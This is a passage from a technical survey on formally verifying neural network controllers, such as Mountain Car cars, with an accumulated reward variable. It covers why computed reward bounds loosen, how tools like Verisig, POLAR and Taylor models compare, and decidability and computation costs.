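$$G = 100 - 0.1\sum_k u_k^2 \;\ge\; 100 - 0.1N$$

For $N = 100$, the right-hand side is 90. In ten of the twelve verified subsets, the proof that the car arrives within 100 steps therefore implies the reward bound, without tracking the reward.

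The other two subsets have step limits of 109 and 112, which alone guarantee returns of only 89.1 and 88.8. Proving a return of 90 also required showing that the squares of the commands sum to at most 100, which is an average of 0.917 per step over 109 steps or 0.893 over 112. A car that used 94 per cent of full thrust throughout would satisfy both conditions, so the bound on control effort did not have to be very accurate.

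A threshold of 95 would have tested the reward variable more strictly, because with a limit of 100 steps the analysis would have had to show that the car used at most half of its available control effort. The study reports only the threshold of 90 for each subset, not the range Flow* computed for the return, so the true worst case could be anywhere between 90 and 100.

A check that every car arrives within 112 steps would also have exposed the failure at the start position −0.6. A return of 88 means that the penalties for the commands added up to 12 points, which takes at least 120 steps (or about 115 if 88 is rounded).

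This overlap between return and arrival time arises because the reward is a large bonus at the goal minus a small penalty per step. It would disappear if the penalty varied widely from step to step, as it might if it depended on fuel use, because a limit on the number of steps would then imply only a weak bound on the return.

How the model kept track of the reward is less certain. Ivanov and colleagues define the reward but do not give a rule for accumulating it, so the rule $z := z - 0.1u^2$, with 100 added at the goal, is a reconstruction. They must have bounded the control effort, because in two subsets the bound of 90 does not follow from the step limit. But instead of using such a rule in the model, they could have taken the computed range of $u$ at each step and added up the worst cases afterwards. That sum is also a valid bound, though often a looser one, because it combines the strongest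 command at every step even if no single run includes them all.

### Later work on Mountain Car

*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) kept the reward property and improved Verisig. The improved tool approximates each neuron directly with a polynomial instead of integrating a differential equation for each one. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the line $0.5 + 0.25x$ is within 0.003 of the sigmoid, so the tool can use that line with an error interval.

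Most Mountain Car subsets then took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. Because the bound was false at −0.6, the authors verified it only for starts between −0.59 and −0.4, and they still divided that range by hand. *POLAR express* later presented a tool that, according to its developers, is more efficient and computes tighter reachable sets than the tools they compared it with. A tighter tool might prove a threshold above 90 for the same controller.

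Some other groups working on the benchmark have bounded the expected return with reward martingales, a type of certificate that needs no reward variable. Others have verified that the car arrives but did not analyze the return.

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used the same equations for the car but allowed only the commands −1, 0 and 1. Their network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons, and they trained it to imitate a controller they computed by other means. They proved that the car reaches the goal from every position and velocity in the model, a much larger initial set than Verisig's.

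To do this, they divided the positions and velocities into 341,523 cells. A separate network verifier found every command the network can issue within each cell, which took 73 seconds with the faster of two verifiers. The network can issue more than one command in fewer than 1 per cent of the cells. They tried sampling 100 random points per cell instead, but this missed a command in one cell, so a proof based on the samples would not have been sound.

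Julian and Kochenderfer used the possible commands to compute which cells the car can enter at the next step, and repeated this until only states at the goal remained. A cell that the car could apparently still occupy at the next step would stay in the reachable set forever, as if the car could get stuck there, so they kept subdividing such cells until they could prove that the car left them.

They describe their result as a guarantee of arrival, but it also bounds the return. Their reward is −1 for every step before the goal, so the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps. Proving that every car arrives within $T$ steps therefore also proves that every return is at least $-T$. The proof needs no separate reward variable because the step counter already determines the return.

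Verisig was one of three entrants in the first competition for tools that verify neural network control systems, held in 2019, but Mountain Car was not among the benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) lists five benchmarks, all of which specify properties of the physical state, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. One of them, balancing a pole on a cart, is a standard reinforcement learning task in which the controller usually earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up. A proof that the pole stays up for a given number of steps would therefore also bound the return, but the benchmark's specification limits only the cart's position and the pole's angle.

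In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the reward with a goal region and verify controllers that receive camera images instead of positions and velocities. No equation describes what a camera will record, so they train another network to generate an image from the car's state and analyse the control loop with this network in place of the camera. Their proofs apply to the real camera only to the extent that the generated images lead to the same commands as real ones.

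For Mountain Car, they check whether the car reaches a position of at least 0.45 within 20 steps. They trained the controllers to maximise a task reward, but state that they defined the goal sets independently of it. Under the reward in the Verisig study, arriving within 20 steps would imply a return of at least 98, because 20 commands reduce the return by at most 2 points. However, a car that misses the deadline could still earn a high return. Their initial set includes cars at rest near the bottom of the valley, and a car that takes 90 steps from there would return at least 91.

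Geng and colleagues also automate the division of the initial set, which Verisig's users had to do by hand. They distinguish two reasons a tool may fail on a cell of starting states. A mixed cell contains some states that satisfy the property and some that violate it, so no tool can verify it as a whole. In a loose cell, all states have the same outcome, but the computed set is too large to show it.

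The tool runs 1,000 simulations to predict where the property changes from true to false, and splits mixed cells across that boundary. It splits loose cells along the state variable that most affects the controller's commands. The simulations affect only where and when the tool splits, and every verdict still comes from a sound reachable set. The same approach could apply to a return bound, with the boundary at a return of 90 instead of at the edge of a goal region. For Verisig's last subset, it could show which starts between −0.6 and −0.59 fall short and which a finer division could verify.

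## Why can the computed reward bound be much looser than the truth?

A tool may fail to prove a return of at least 90 even though the worst return is 92, because its computed range for the reward variable $z$ extends down to 40. This gap can arise even when the computed ranges for position and velocity are almost exact, because adding up rewards introduces its own errors.

Consider a tool that computes a set of states $\hat X_k$ for each step $k$ and adds up the lowest reward in each set. Let $X_k$ be the true reachable set, $r(x)$ the reward in state $x$ under the given controller, and $G_{\min}$ the worst return of any run. The gap between $G_{\min}$ and the computed bound is

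$$\sum_k\Bigl(\min_{X_k} r-\min_{\hat X_k} r\Bigr)\;+\;\Bigl(G_{\min}-\sum_k\min_{X_k} r\Bigr)$$

The sum on the left comes from states in the computed sets that the system cannot reach. The bracket on the right can be large even if every computed set is exact, because the lowest rewards at different steps may come from different runs.

### How errors add up over an episode

Suppose the computed set at step $k$ has width $w_k$, and the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state. ($L$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant.) The reward at that step then has a range at most $Lw_k$ wide, so after $N$ steps

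$$\text{width of } z_N \;\le\; L\,(w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_{N-1})$$

A tool that adds intervals can reach this limit. Some of the width may be real, since different starting states can have different returns, but the formula shows how quickly the range can grow.

The growth depends on how the widths change from step to step. If each step multiplies the width by $a$ and adds a new error $c$, then $w_{k+1} = a\,w_k + c$. The table gives the upper limit on the width of $z$ after 100 steps, with $L = 1$ and an initial width of 0.1.

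| Widths of the computed sets | No fresh error | Fresh error of 0.01 per step | Same fresh error, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting, $a = 0.9$ | 1.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Neutral, $a = 1$ | 10 | 59.5 | 5.6 |
| Expanding, $a = 1.1$ | 13,780 | 27,549 | 356 |

In the contracting case with fresh errors, the computed set for the state stays 0.1 wide, which most users would consider excellent, but the range of $z$ grows by 0.1 at every step. A controller can correct an error in position, but the rule $z_{k+1} = z_k + r_k$ never shrinks an error that is already in the total.

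With a discount factor $\gamma$, the width of $z$ stays bounded over any horizon if $\gamma a$ is less than 1. In the last row, $\gamma a$ is 1.045, so the width still grows exponentially, but more slowly than without discounting.

The factor $a$ describes the computed sets and can exceed 1 even if the real system doesn't stretch its sets. For example, suppose a system rotates its states by 45 degrees at each step and the tool encloses every result in an upright box. An upright square with sides of length 1 needs a box with sides of about 1.41 after one step and 2 after two steps, although the true set is then an upright square with sides of length 1 again. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times too wide. Akinwande and colleagues think this growth, called the wrapping effect, likely explains why a rival tool outperformed theirs on benchmarks in which a vehicle's heading turns.

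Errors can also grow suddenly. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the error interval for the network's command grows from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. If the reward subtracted 1 point per unit of command, interval addition would widen the range of $z$ by at least 1.96 at the third step and 8.94 at the fourth.

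The closest published measurement of a loose reward bound is in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023). Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri trained controllers for four simulated robots and computed a lower bound on the total reward when an adversary may slightly alter every sensor reading. Their total starts at zero, and each step adds an interval of possible rewards. Certifying a good reward per step became harder as the horizon grew. The bounds were poor by 10 steps for the Ant robot and by 20 for the HalfCheetah robot, whereas episodes in these tasks usually last up to 1,000 steps.

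Yang and colleagues attribute this both to the adversary, whose effects really do accumulate, and to over-approximation. Their experiment does not separate these two causes, or show how much of the over-approximation arises in the accumulated reward rather than in the states. No published measurement appears to isolate the reward variable.

### Losing the link between state and reward

The simplest example of a lost link is a system that flips the sign of its state at every step:

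$$x_{k+1} = -x_k, \qquad x_0 \in [-1, 1], \qquad r(x_k) = x_k$$

A run that starts at 0.7 earns 0.7, then −0.7, then 0.7. Each pair of rewards cancels, so the return is exactly 0 after any even number of steps $2m$, wherever the run starts.

Interval arithmetic finds the correct range for the state at every step, from −1 to 1. But it then adds this range to $z$ each time, without recording that a run with a high reward now will have a low one next. After $2m$ steps it gives

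$$z_{2m} \in [-2m,\ 2m]$$

After 100 steps, the computed range of accumulated reward is −100 to 100, so the best lower bound the analysis can prove is −100. More precise state ranges would not help, because the state ranges are already exact.

We now write the starting state as a symbol $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 and keep the symbol in every later expression. The state alternates between $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, so the total is $\alpha$ after one step and $\alpha - \alpha = 0$ after two. Each later pair of steps also adds 0, so the computed return after $2m$ steps is exactly 0.

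Adding the reward intervals from each step sometimes gives exact bounds on the total. Yang and colleagues give a two-step example in which the state starts at 1, the controller's action equals the observed state, and the next state and the reward both equal state plus action. (I omit the example's random noise, which averages to zero.) The adversary can shift the observations by $e_0$ and $e_1$, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Their interval calculation bounds the total between 4 and 8. These bounds are exact because the total is $6 + 3e_0 + e_1$ and the same shifts are worst for both rewards.

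If the controller instead chooses minus the observed state, it steers the system towards zero. The true total is then $-e_0 - e_1$, which lies between −1 and 1, but interval addition gives −2 to 2. This is because the controller compensates at the second step for the error that $e_0$ caused at the first, and interval addition does not account for that. Good feedback controllers compensate for deviations, so the problem probably also occurs outside invented examples.

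Losing the link between state and command can also loosen the bound, especially if the reward depends on both. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) criticises methods that lose this link by applying both extreme commands at every state, as in the earlier one-neuron example.

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect for a car that brakes for an obstacle about 97 metres ahead. One network chooses the braking force, and another converts this force and the car's speed into an acceleration. Methods based on intervals or polyhedra did not preserve the relation between force and speed, and their errors grew rapidly after only two steps. A method that preserved it had almost no error for the first 45 steps. However, these errors concern the car's motion,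 and adding a reward variable would create another relation to preserve.

### Squares, kinks and jumps in the reward

Even for a single step, a tool can only estimate the range of most rewards. Tools commonly enclose the reward between two straight lines, which preserves some of its dependence on the state.

For a square such as the effort penalty $-0.1u^2$, this works well on narrow ranges. If $u$ has a range of width $w$, two parallel lines can enclose $u^2$ with a gap of $w^2/4$ between them, so halving the width cuts the gap to a quarter. But the tool must treat the expression as a square. If it multiplies the interval from −1 to 1 by itself as if the two factors were unrelated, it gets −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

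A reward based on energy use may contain a product, such as force times speed. Li and colleagues enclose each product between four planes, known as McCormick envelopes. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most half the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges, so it shrinks quickly as both ranges narrow.

Absolute values are harder because they have a kink at zero. On a range of width $w$ centred on zero, the gap between the two lines is $w/2$, so halving the width only halves the gap. Splitting the range at zero removes the gap, because $|x|$ is a straight line on either side.

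Methods based on derivatives cannot handle the kink directly. *ReachNN* (2019) therefore uses Bernstein polynomials, which are built from a function's values at evenly spaced points, and adds a bound on the error. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan et al., 2021) gives a tight version of this bound for $\max(0,x)$, which can be used to write $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The polynomial is never below the function and overshoots most at the kink. On $[-1,1]$, the formula gives an error interval 0.25 wide for degree 2 and still 0.19 wide for degree 4.

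Clipping a reward, for instance to between −1 and 1, creates two more kinks. But it also limits how loose the bound can get, because no step can widen the range of $z$ by more than 2, however large the set of states has become.

An indicator bonus, which the system earns only if some condition holds, makes the reward jump, so no finite $L$ exists and the error formula above fails. Tran and colleagues trained their braking controller with a reward that jumps in this way, though they verified the car's safety and not the reward. A car that stops more than 5 metres from the obstacle loses 20 points, plus 1.6 for each metre beyond 5. If the computed range of stopping distances is 4.9 to 5.1 metres, the reward for stopping could be 0 or anything from −20 to −20.16.

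A tool can widen the range of $z$ by 20.16, or it can split the set at 5 metres and continue with two sets, each with its own range for $z$. A hybrid automaton would represent this split as a switch to one of two modes. Splitting keeps track of which cars incurred the penalty, but the tool then has more sets to follow.

If the jump is replaced with a smooth function, the proof applies to the smoothed return, which may be higher than the real one, so a lower bound on the smoothed return is not a sound lower bound on the real return. Suppose a bonus of 100 for reaching $x \ge 0$ becomes $100\,\sigma(10x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A car that stops at $x = -0.1$ has not reached the goal, but its smoothed bonus is about 27.

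There are two ways to repair this. The tool can add an interval that covers the difference between the two functions, but here that difference is as large as 50 points near the goal line. Alternatively, the tool can use a replacement that stays at or below the true reward everywhere, such as a ramp that begins at $x = 0$ and reaches 100 at $x = 0.1$. Any lower bound proved with the ramp also holds for the true reward. But the ramp has a slope of 1,000, so a small uncertainty in position still produces a large uncertainty in reward, and a car that only just reaches the goal receives almost no reward. For an upper bound, the replacement has to stay at or above the true reward.

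When a network chooses among discrete actions, such as full left, full right and coasting, a tiny change in the state can change the command completely, and with it the reward for that step. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a search that identifies the regions of states in which the network chooses each action. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) stores reachable states as pairs of a box and a command. With a separate range of $z$ for each pair, a tool could compute the reward for each run from the action actually taken. The number of pairs grows whenever a box crosses the boundary between two actions.

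### When the episode may already have ended

The time an episode ends is another source of jumps, and often the worst. Suppose the computed set of car positions is 0.3 units long and moves towards the goal line at 0.02 units per step, so it takes 15 steps to cross. During those steps, some cars in the set have finished and others have not, so the tool has to divide the set repeatedly. It can end up with 15 sets of finished cars, one for each arrival time, and a shrinking set of cars still on their way.

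If the tool merges these sets to save work, a larger bonus means a wider range for $z$. A car that has lost 8 points to penalties has a total of −8 just before the goal and 92 just after it, and the merged set's range must include both. The merged set no longer records which cars have received the bonus, so the tool's lower bound may omit the 100 points even after every car has arrived.

Keeping the sets separate only partly solves the problem. If the computed set of unfinished cars still contains even one state at the horizon, the lower bound for the whole set omits the bonus, even if no real car can be in that state. A small error in position can then lower the bound by 100 points, whereas without a bonus in the reward it might lower it by a fraction of a point.

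How the tool checks for arrival also matters. Akinwande and colleagues' definition of safety lets each run reach the goal at its own time, but their reachability check passes only if the whole computed set lies inside the goal at a single step. If cars can leave the goal, the set may never fit inside it, even though every car passes through. A goal mode in which the state stays constant avoids this problem.

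When the bonus is the same for every run, the user can account for it separately. The user first proves that every run reaches the goal within the horizon and receives the bonus exactly once. The reward variable then needs to track only the penalties, and the user adds the bonus of 100 to the result. With a penalty of at most 0.1 per step, a 15-step uncertainty in the arrival time now loosens the bound by at most 1.5 points.

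### How different sets carry the link

Tools differ in how they describe a set of states, and this determines how much of the relation between $x$ and $z$ they can keep.

An interval gives each variable its own range and keeps no relation between variables. A zonotope starts from a centre and adds fixed vectors, each multiplied by a symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1. If $x = \alpha$ and $z = 3 + \alpha$, the shared symbol means that $z$ is always 3 more than $x$. A star set has the same form, but with linear constraints on the combinations of symbol values.

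A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of symbols, so it can store $z = \alpha^2$ exactly. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses the same symbols for the state and the network's commands, which preserves the relation between them when the two sets are combined. A reward variable could share these symbols too. Taylor models, which Flow* used for Mountain Car, consist of a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval called the remainder.

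In the sign-flip example with reward $x$, all of these except the interval give the correct return of 0, because the relation is linear. A reward of $x^3$ shows further differences between them. The true return after an even number of steps is still 0, but a straight line can only approximate a cube. The best line on the range from −1 to 1 is $0.75x$, with an error of up to ±0.25. The linear parts cancel from one step to the next, but the errors add up.

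| Representation | Relation it can keep between $x$ and $z$ | Computed return after 100 steps, reward $x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | None | −100 to 100 |
| Zonotope | Linear | −25 to 25 |
| Star set | Linear, with constraints | −25 to 25 |
| Taylor model of order 2 | Quadratic | −100 to 100 |
| Taylor model of order 3 | Cubic | 0 |
| Polynomial zonotope with cubes | Cubic | 0 |

The order-2 Taylor model does no better than intervals because $x^3$ has no terms of order 2 or lower around zero, so the entire reward goes into the remainder.

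Star sets work better for piecewise linear rewards such as $|x|$, because a tool can split a star at the kink and treat each part exactly, as Tran and colleagues do for neurons of the form $\max(0,x)$. The number of stars grows over time, so Tran and colleagues also offer a faster version that replaces all the stars with one box after every step. In the braking example, this barely changed the computed motion of the car. With a reward variable in the model, however, the box would discard the relation between $x$ and $z$ at every step, and the sign-flip example would again give −100 to 100. A method can therefore be very accurate for physical states and still produce a loose reward bound.

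*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar trade-off with hybrid zonotopes, which can represent piecewise linear sets exactly. Their size grows with the number of neurons whose input may fall on either side of the activation function's kink, counted over all time steps. To limit this growth, the method replaces the exact behaviour of some neurons with a simpler enclosure.

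With Taylor models, the looseness comes mainly from the remainders. When a tool adds a reward to $z$, terms in the polynomials can cancel, but the remainders cannot. *POLAR express* notes that the remainders are ordinary intervals, so they also suffer from the wrapping effect. Huang and colleagues reduce this effect by storing the linear operations on a remainder and applying them together later, instead of computing a new interval each time. Kochdumper and colleagues report that polynomial zonotopes avoid the rapid growth of remainders. They also criticise the tool JuliaReach for losing dependencies when it converts Taylor models into zonotopes.

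Even with an exact polynomial for $z$, the tool must still find the polynomial's lowest value to get an exact bound. Kochdumper and colleagues consider exact bounds too computationally demanding, so they use a quick estimate that treats each term separately. For $z = \alpha^2 - \alpha$, this gives a lower bound of −1, although the true minimum is −0.25.

### Tightening the bound

Splitting the initial set is the most widely applicable remedy, since it makes every $w_k$ in the error formula smaller. Everett and colleagues combined it with linear bounds on the network and obtained reachable sets five times less conservative than those of an earlier method. In the sign-flip example with reward $x$, dividing the starting range into $n$ equal pieces narrows the interval result to between $-2m/n$ and $2m/n$. Getting within 0.1 of the true return after 100 steps takes 1,000 pieces, and dividing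 each of three state variables this finely would take a billion.

Splitting the starting states also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that disturbances add at every later step. Akinwande and colleagues therefore let their tool split the set at intermediate steps too. With the same number of pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks. Splitting the range of $z$ would not help if $z$ has no effect on the system, because the pieces would all go through the same steps and together cover the same range.

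Another remedy is to analyse multiple steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) identifies repeated enclosure in boxes as a cause of excessive conservatism, and encodes two steps at once to reduce it. Li and colleagues go further in a planning problem, treating the total cost over the horizon as a single function of the actions. If a controller chose the actions, the same approach would bound the return directly as a function of the starting state, without computing a range for $z$ at each step.

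This fixes the lost link, but not the error from enclosing each nonlinear operation. Those enclosures also depend on ranges for the intermediate states. Akinwande and colleagues first compute these ranges with boxes, so a poor first pass leads to looser enclosures in the second. Longer joint analyses also need more computation, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes the usual compromise: analyse a few steps at a time and accept some error from one block to the next. If a tool encloses the states and $z$ in a box between blocks, it loses the link there. Tools that keep symbols throughout can also lose it, because they have to merge old symbols when there are too many.

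Higher-order polynomials help when the reward and the dynamics are smooth. Huang and colleagues measured the width of the remainder for one state variable of a quadrotor after 50 steps. For a small initial set, going from order 2 to order 4 approximately halved the width, from 0.00012 to 0.000062. For an initial set twice as wide in each dimension, the remainder's width fell from 0.0011 to 0.00019. At four times the width of the smallest set, order 2 failed. At eight times, order 4 succeeded only with all their improvements enabled, and the remainder was about 600 times as wide as for the smallest set. Raising the order is of limited use at a kink, and it cannot make a jump continuous.

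None of these remedies can narrow the true range of returns. If permitted disturbances can reduce the return to 70, even the best tool will compute a lower bound of 70. Raising that bound would require a narrower set of disturbances or a better controller.

The controller also affects how loose the bounds are. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two controllers for the same simulated vehicle, with different weights on a penalty for the size of the computed reachable sets. The controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but the same fast verifier computed much tighter sets for the one trained with the larger penalty. Yang and colleagues similarly penalised the difference between the ordinary total reward and the certified worst case during training, and the resulting controllers had better certified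 rewards than those trained by the same method without the penalty. Yang and colleagues' poor bounds for Ant and HalfCheetah come from controllers trained with this penalty.

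## How hard is the enlarged problem, and what does it cost to compute?

No algorithm can determine, for every neural network controller and every plant, whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. This holds with or without a reward variable. The question is easier over a fixed number of steps, and how much computation the reward variable adds depends on the method. A method that divides the state space into cells may need thousands of times as many cells, while one that describes sets with polynomials may store only a sixth more numbers.

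### Limits that exist without the reward variable

Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that reachability is undecidable for these systems. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs whose instructions each add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

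Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network that takes the current line number and counter values of a two-counter machine and outputs their values after one more instruction. The plant only returns this output as the next state. The closed loop then reaches the program's last line exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether the machine stops.

To apply the right instruction, the network has to recognise the current line. For a whole-number line $p$, a few neurons of the form $\max(0,x)$ can test whether $p = \ell$:

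$$h = \max(0,\ p-\ell+1), \qquad a = \max\bigl(0,\ h - 2\max(0,\ h-1)\bigr)$$

With $\ell = 5$, lines 4, 5 and 6 give $h$ = 0, 1 and 2, and $a$ = 0, 1 and 0.

The result needs only integer weights, one starting state, and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. A single hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs can grow with the program. The problem is therefore hard even with simple physics and a small initial set, though the proof relies on unbounded counters and infinite runs.

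Verifying a reward bound can be as hard as deciding whether the machine ever stops. Suppose the system earns −1 whenever it is at the last line and 0 everywhere else. Then the total never falls below 0 exactly when the machine never stops. Conversely, if the reward is piecewise linear, adding the accumulated reward $z$ to a piecewise linear plant produces another piecewise linear plant, so the reward variable creates no new kind of difficulty.

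Discounting helps if a small error is acceptable. The exact claim "the discounted return is at least 0" is still undecidable, by the same argument. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a machine that stops after 10,000 steps changes the return by less than $10^{-41}$. An analysis can therefore cut off the infinite sum if rewards are bounded, as described earlier.

With a fixed number of steps, the problem can be solved exactly for some systems. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a proof that reachability through a single pass of a $\max(0,x)$ network is NP-complete. If the plant is continuous and piecewise linear, $N$ steps of the closed loop are equivalent to one pass through a network about $N$ times as deep, and a piecewise linear return is one more output of that network. A quadratic penalty such as $-0.1u^2$ leads instead to polynomial inequalities, which are decidable in principle, but solving them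 exactly is usually far too slow. Sigmoid neurons introduce exponentials, which the standard decision procedure for polynomials cannot handle.

For plants that switch between linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a procedure that checks one horizon after another. It eventually finds a violation if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. With a piecewise linear reward, it would eventually refute any false claim that the total never falls below 90, but might never confirm a true one.

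### Costs that only observe

The problem can be much easier when nothing depends on the accumulated cost, as in priced timed automata. Behrmann and colleagues compute the minimum cost exactly for these automata by grouping sets of clock readings into regions. Two sets belong to the same region if each clock has the same whole-number part in both and the clocks' fractional parts are in the same order, with the same ones equal to zero. Guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, so every set of readings in a region permits the same jumps. Once a clock passes the largest number in any guard, its exact value no longer matters, so finitely many regions are enough.

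Each region stores a cost for each of its corners, and the cost at any point inside is a weighted average of these. With two clocks, for example, a region can be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the corner costs are 2, 5 and 3, the cost in the middle is 3.33 and the lowest cost is 2. The three corner costs determine the cost at each of the infinitely many clock readings in the triangle. If a guard could test the cost, two points in the same triangle might permit different jumps, and the region could no longer be treated as a single state.

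*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proved that adding a single stopwatch that guards can test makes reachability undecidable for timed automata. A stopwatch is a variable that advances at rate 1 in some modes and stands still in others. A price variable can have the same rates, but guards cannot test it.

Questions about systems with several totals can be undecidable even if no guard tests the totals. Fränzle, Shirmohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *Costs and Rewards in Priced Timed Automata*, give an example in which each pass through a loop adds the same amount $x$ to a cost and to a reward. The question is whether a run can finish with a cost of at most 1 and a reward of at least 1. Both totals are $nx$ after $n$ passes, so the run meets both limits only if $nx$ is exactly 1. The two limits therefore test $x$ as strictly as a guard would.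 They use such tests to encode equations in whole numbers, for which no general algorithm exists.

| Timed automaton with | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cost that guards cannot test | Lowest cost of reaching a target | Computable |
| Several totals, all with upper limits or all with lower limits | Can a run meet every limit? | Decidable |
| Several totals, some with upper and some with lower limits | Can a run meet every limit? | Undecidable in general, decidable for up to three totals |
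| The same, with a tolerance | Can a run meet every limit with room to spare? | Decidable |
| One stopwatch that guards can test | Can a run reach a target? | Undecidable |

With a tolerance, the algorithm may give either answer when a run only narrowly meets the limits. The rows on several totals apply to totals that never decrease. *Reachability for Multi-Priced Timed Automata with Positive and Negative Rates* (Scoones, Shirmohammadi and Worrell, 2024) extends the tolerance result to totals that can rise and fall, such as a reward with both bonuses and penalties.

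Whether each total has a lower or an upper limit depends on what a counterexample would look like. "Every run longer than 20 seconds uses less than 3 litres" fails if some run takes more than 20 seconds and uses at least 3 litres, so both limits are lower limits. "Every run longer than 20 seconds uses at least 3 litres" fails if some run takes more than 20 seconds and uses less than 3 litres, so time has a lower limit and fuel has an upper limit. Both claims are decidable with only these two totals, but adding more totals to the second can make it undecidable.

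Monitoring a total throughout the run can also be harder than checking it at the end. *Verification for Timed Automata extended with Unbounded Discrete Data Structures* (2014) considers automata whose jumps add positive or negative whole numbers to a weight. According to the paper, checking these automata against metric temporal logic, a language for properties with time limits, is decidable because the weight does not affect the automaton's behavior. But it is undecidable whether some run satisfies such a property while its weight never drops below zero. Requiring a nonnegative weight rules out some jumps, as a guard would.

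*Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* (2025) allows guards to test energy directly, for example to switch to a degraded mode when the battery is low. It studies whether an outsider can infer a secret from the energy used. This problem is also undecidable in general, though some special cases are decidable.

Scoones and colleagues report that finding the optimal cost is undecidable in general when prices vary nonlinearly with time. However, *On Nonlinear Prices in Timed Automata* shows that piecewise linear prices reduce to linear ones, and that a cost within any chosen margin of the optimum can still be computed if the price function is Lipschitz continuous.

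A car on a hill is not a timed automaton, so these algorithms do not verify it. But one-way dependence also reduces the computation that approximate methods need.

### The price of one more variable

A grid with $m$ cells per axis has $m^n$ cells for $n$ state variables and $m^{n+1}$ after adding $z$. Finite probabilistic models grow similarly when they track reward levels. For Mountain Car, Julian and Kochenderfer divided positions and velocities into 341,523 cells. For a controller with continuous commands, tracking the accumulated penalty would add another axis to a grid of that size, and the penalty is between 0 and 10 over 100 steps.

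At every step, the analysis has to round the total outward to whole cells, which can lose up to one cell width. Cells 0.1 wide would be useless, because no step has a cost above 0.1 and rounding would count almost every step at that maximum. Cells 0.001 wide would limit the loss to 0.1 over the episode, but they would require 10,000 levels of $z$ for every original cell, or 3.4 billion cells in all. The network analysis would not grow, however, because $z$ is not an input to the network.

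There is a much cheaper way to use the same grid, which is to store only the lowest possible total for each original cell. Let $W_k(c)$ be this total for cell $c$ after $k$ steps. Then

$$W_{k+1}(c') = \min_{c \to c'}\Bigl(W_k(c) + \min_{x \in c} r(x)\Bigr)$$

where the first minimum covers every cell $c$ from which the system might move to $c'$. This takes 341,523 numbers instead of 3.4 billion cells, and there is no rounding of $z$. It resembles the use of corner costs for timed automata, and it works for the same reason. If $z$ affected the motion, runs with different totals could go to different places, and the lowest total would not be enough.

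Hamilton–Jacobi methods also usually rely on a grid. They solve a partial differential equation for a value function $V$, whose sign shows whether the system can reach a target from each state. To handle a cost bound, we can add the remaining budget $b$ as a state variable and find the pairs $(x, b)$ from which the run finishes within budget. For each $x$, these are the budgets at or above the cost of the run from $x$, so the pairs form the epigraph of the cost function, which is the region on and above its graph. With 100 grid points per axis, going from four variables to five raises the number of points from 100 million to 10 billion. At 8 bytes per value, storage grows from 0.8 to 80 gigabytes.

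*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid by training a neural network to approximate $V$. A solver then searches the whole domain for points where the network violates the equation by more than $\varepsilon_2$, or the condition at the final time $T$ by more than $\varepsilon_1$. If there are none, the learned value at time $t$ is within $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ of the true one. If the solver finds a violation, the method trains the network further near that point and repeats the search. The paper's worked example has only two state variables. Adding a budget would still enlarge the domain the solver has to search.

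Methods that follow a set of states through time do not have to cover the whole state space, so the extra variable adds much less to the computing resources they need. The table compares storage for a system with six uncertain state variables.

| Representation | Without $z$ | With $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 20 cells per axis | 64 million cells | 1.28 billion cells |
| Box | 12 numbers | 14 numbers |
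| Zonotope with 60 vectors | 366 numbers | 427 numbers |
| Taylor model of order 3, $z$ needs no symbol | 504 coefficients | 588 coefficients |
| Taylor model of order 3, $z$ has its own symbol | 504 coefficients | 840 coefficients |

In these Taylor models, each uncertain starting value has its own symbol. A polynomial of order $d$ in $p$ symbols has up to $\binom{p+d}{d}$ coefficients, which is 84 for order 3 and six symbols. The variable $z$ starts at exactly 0, so it adds a seventh polynomial without adding a symbol.

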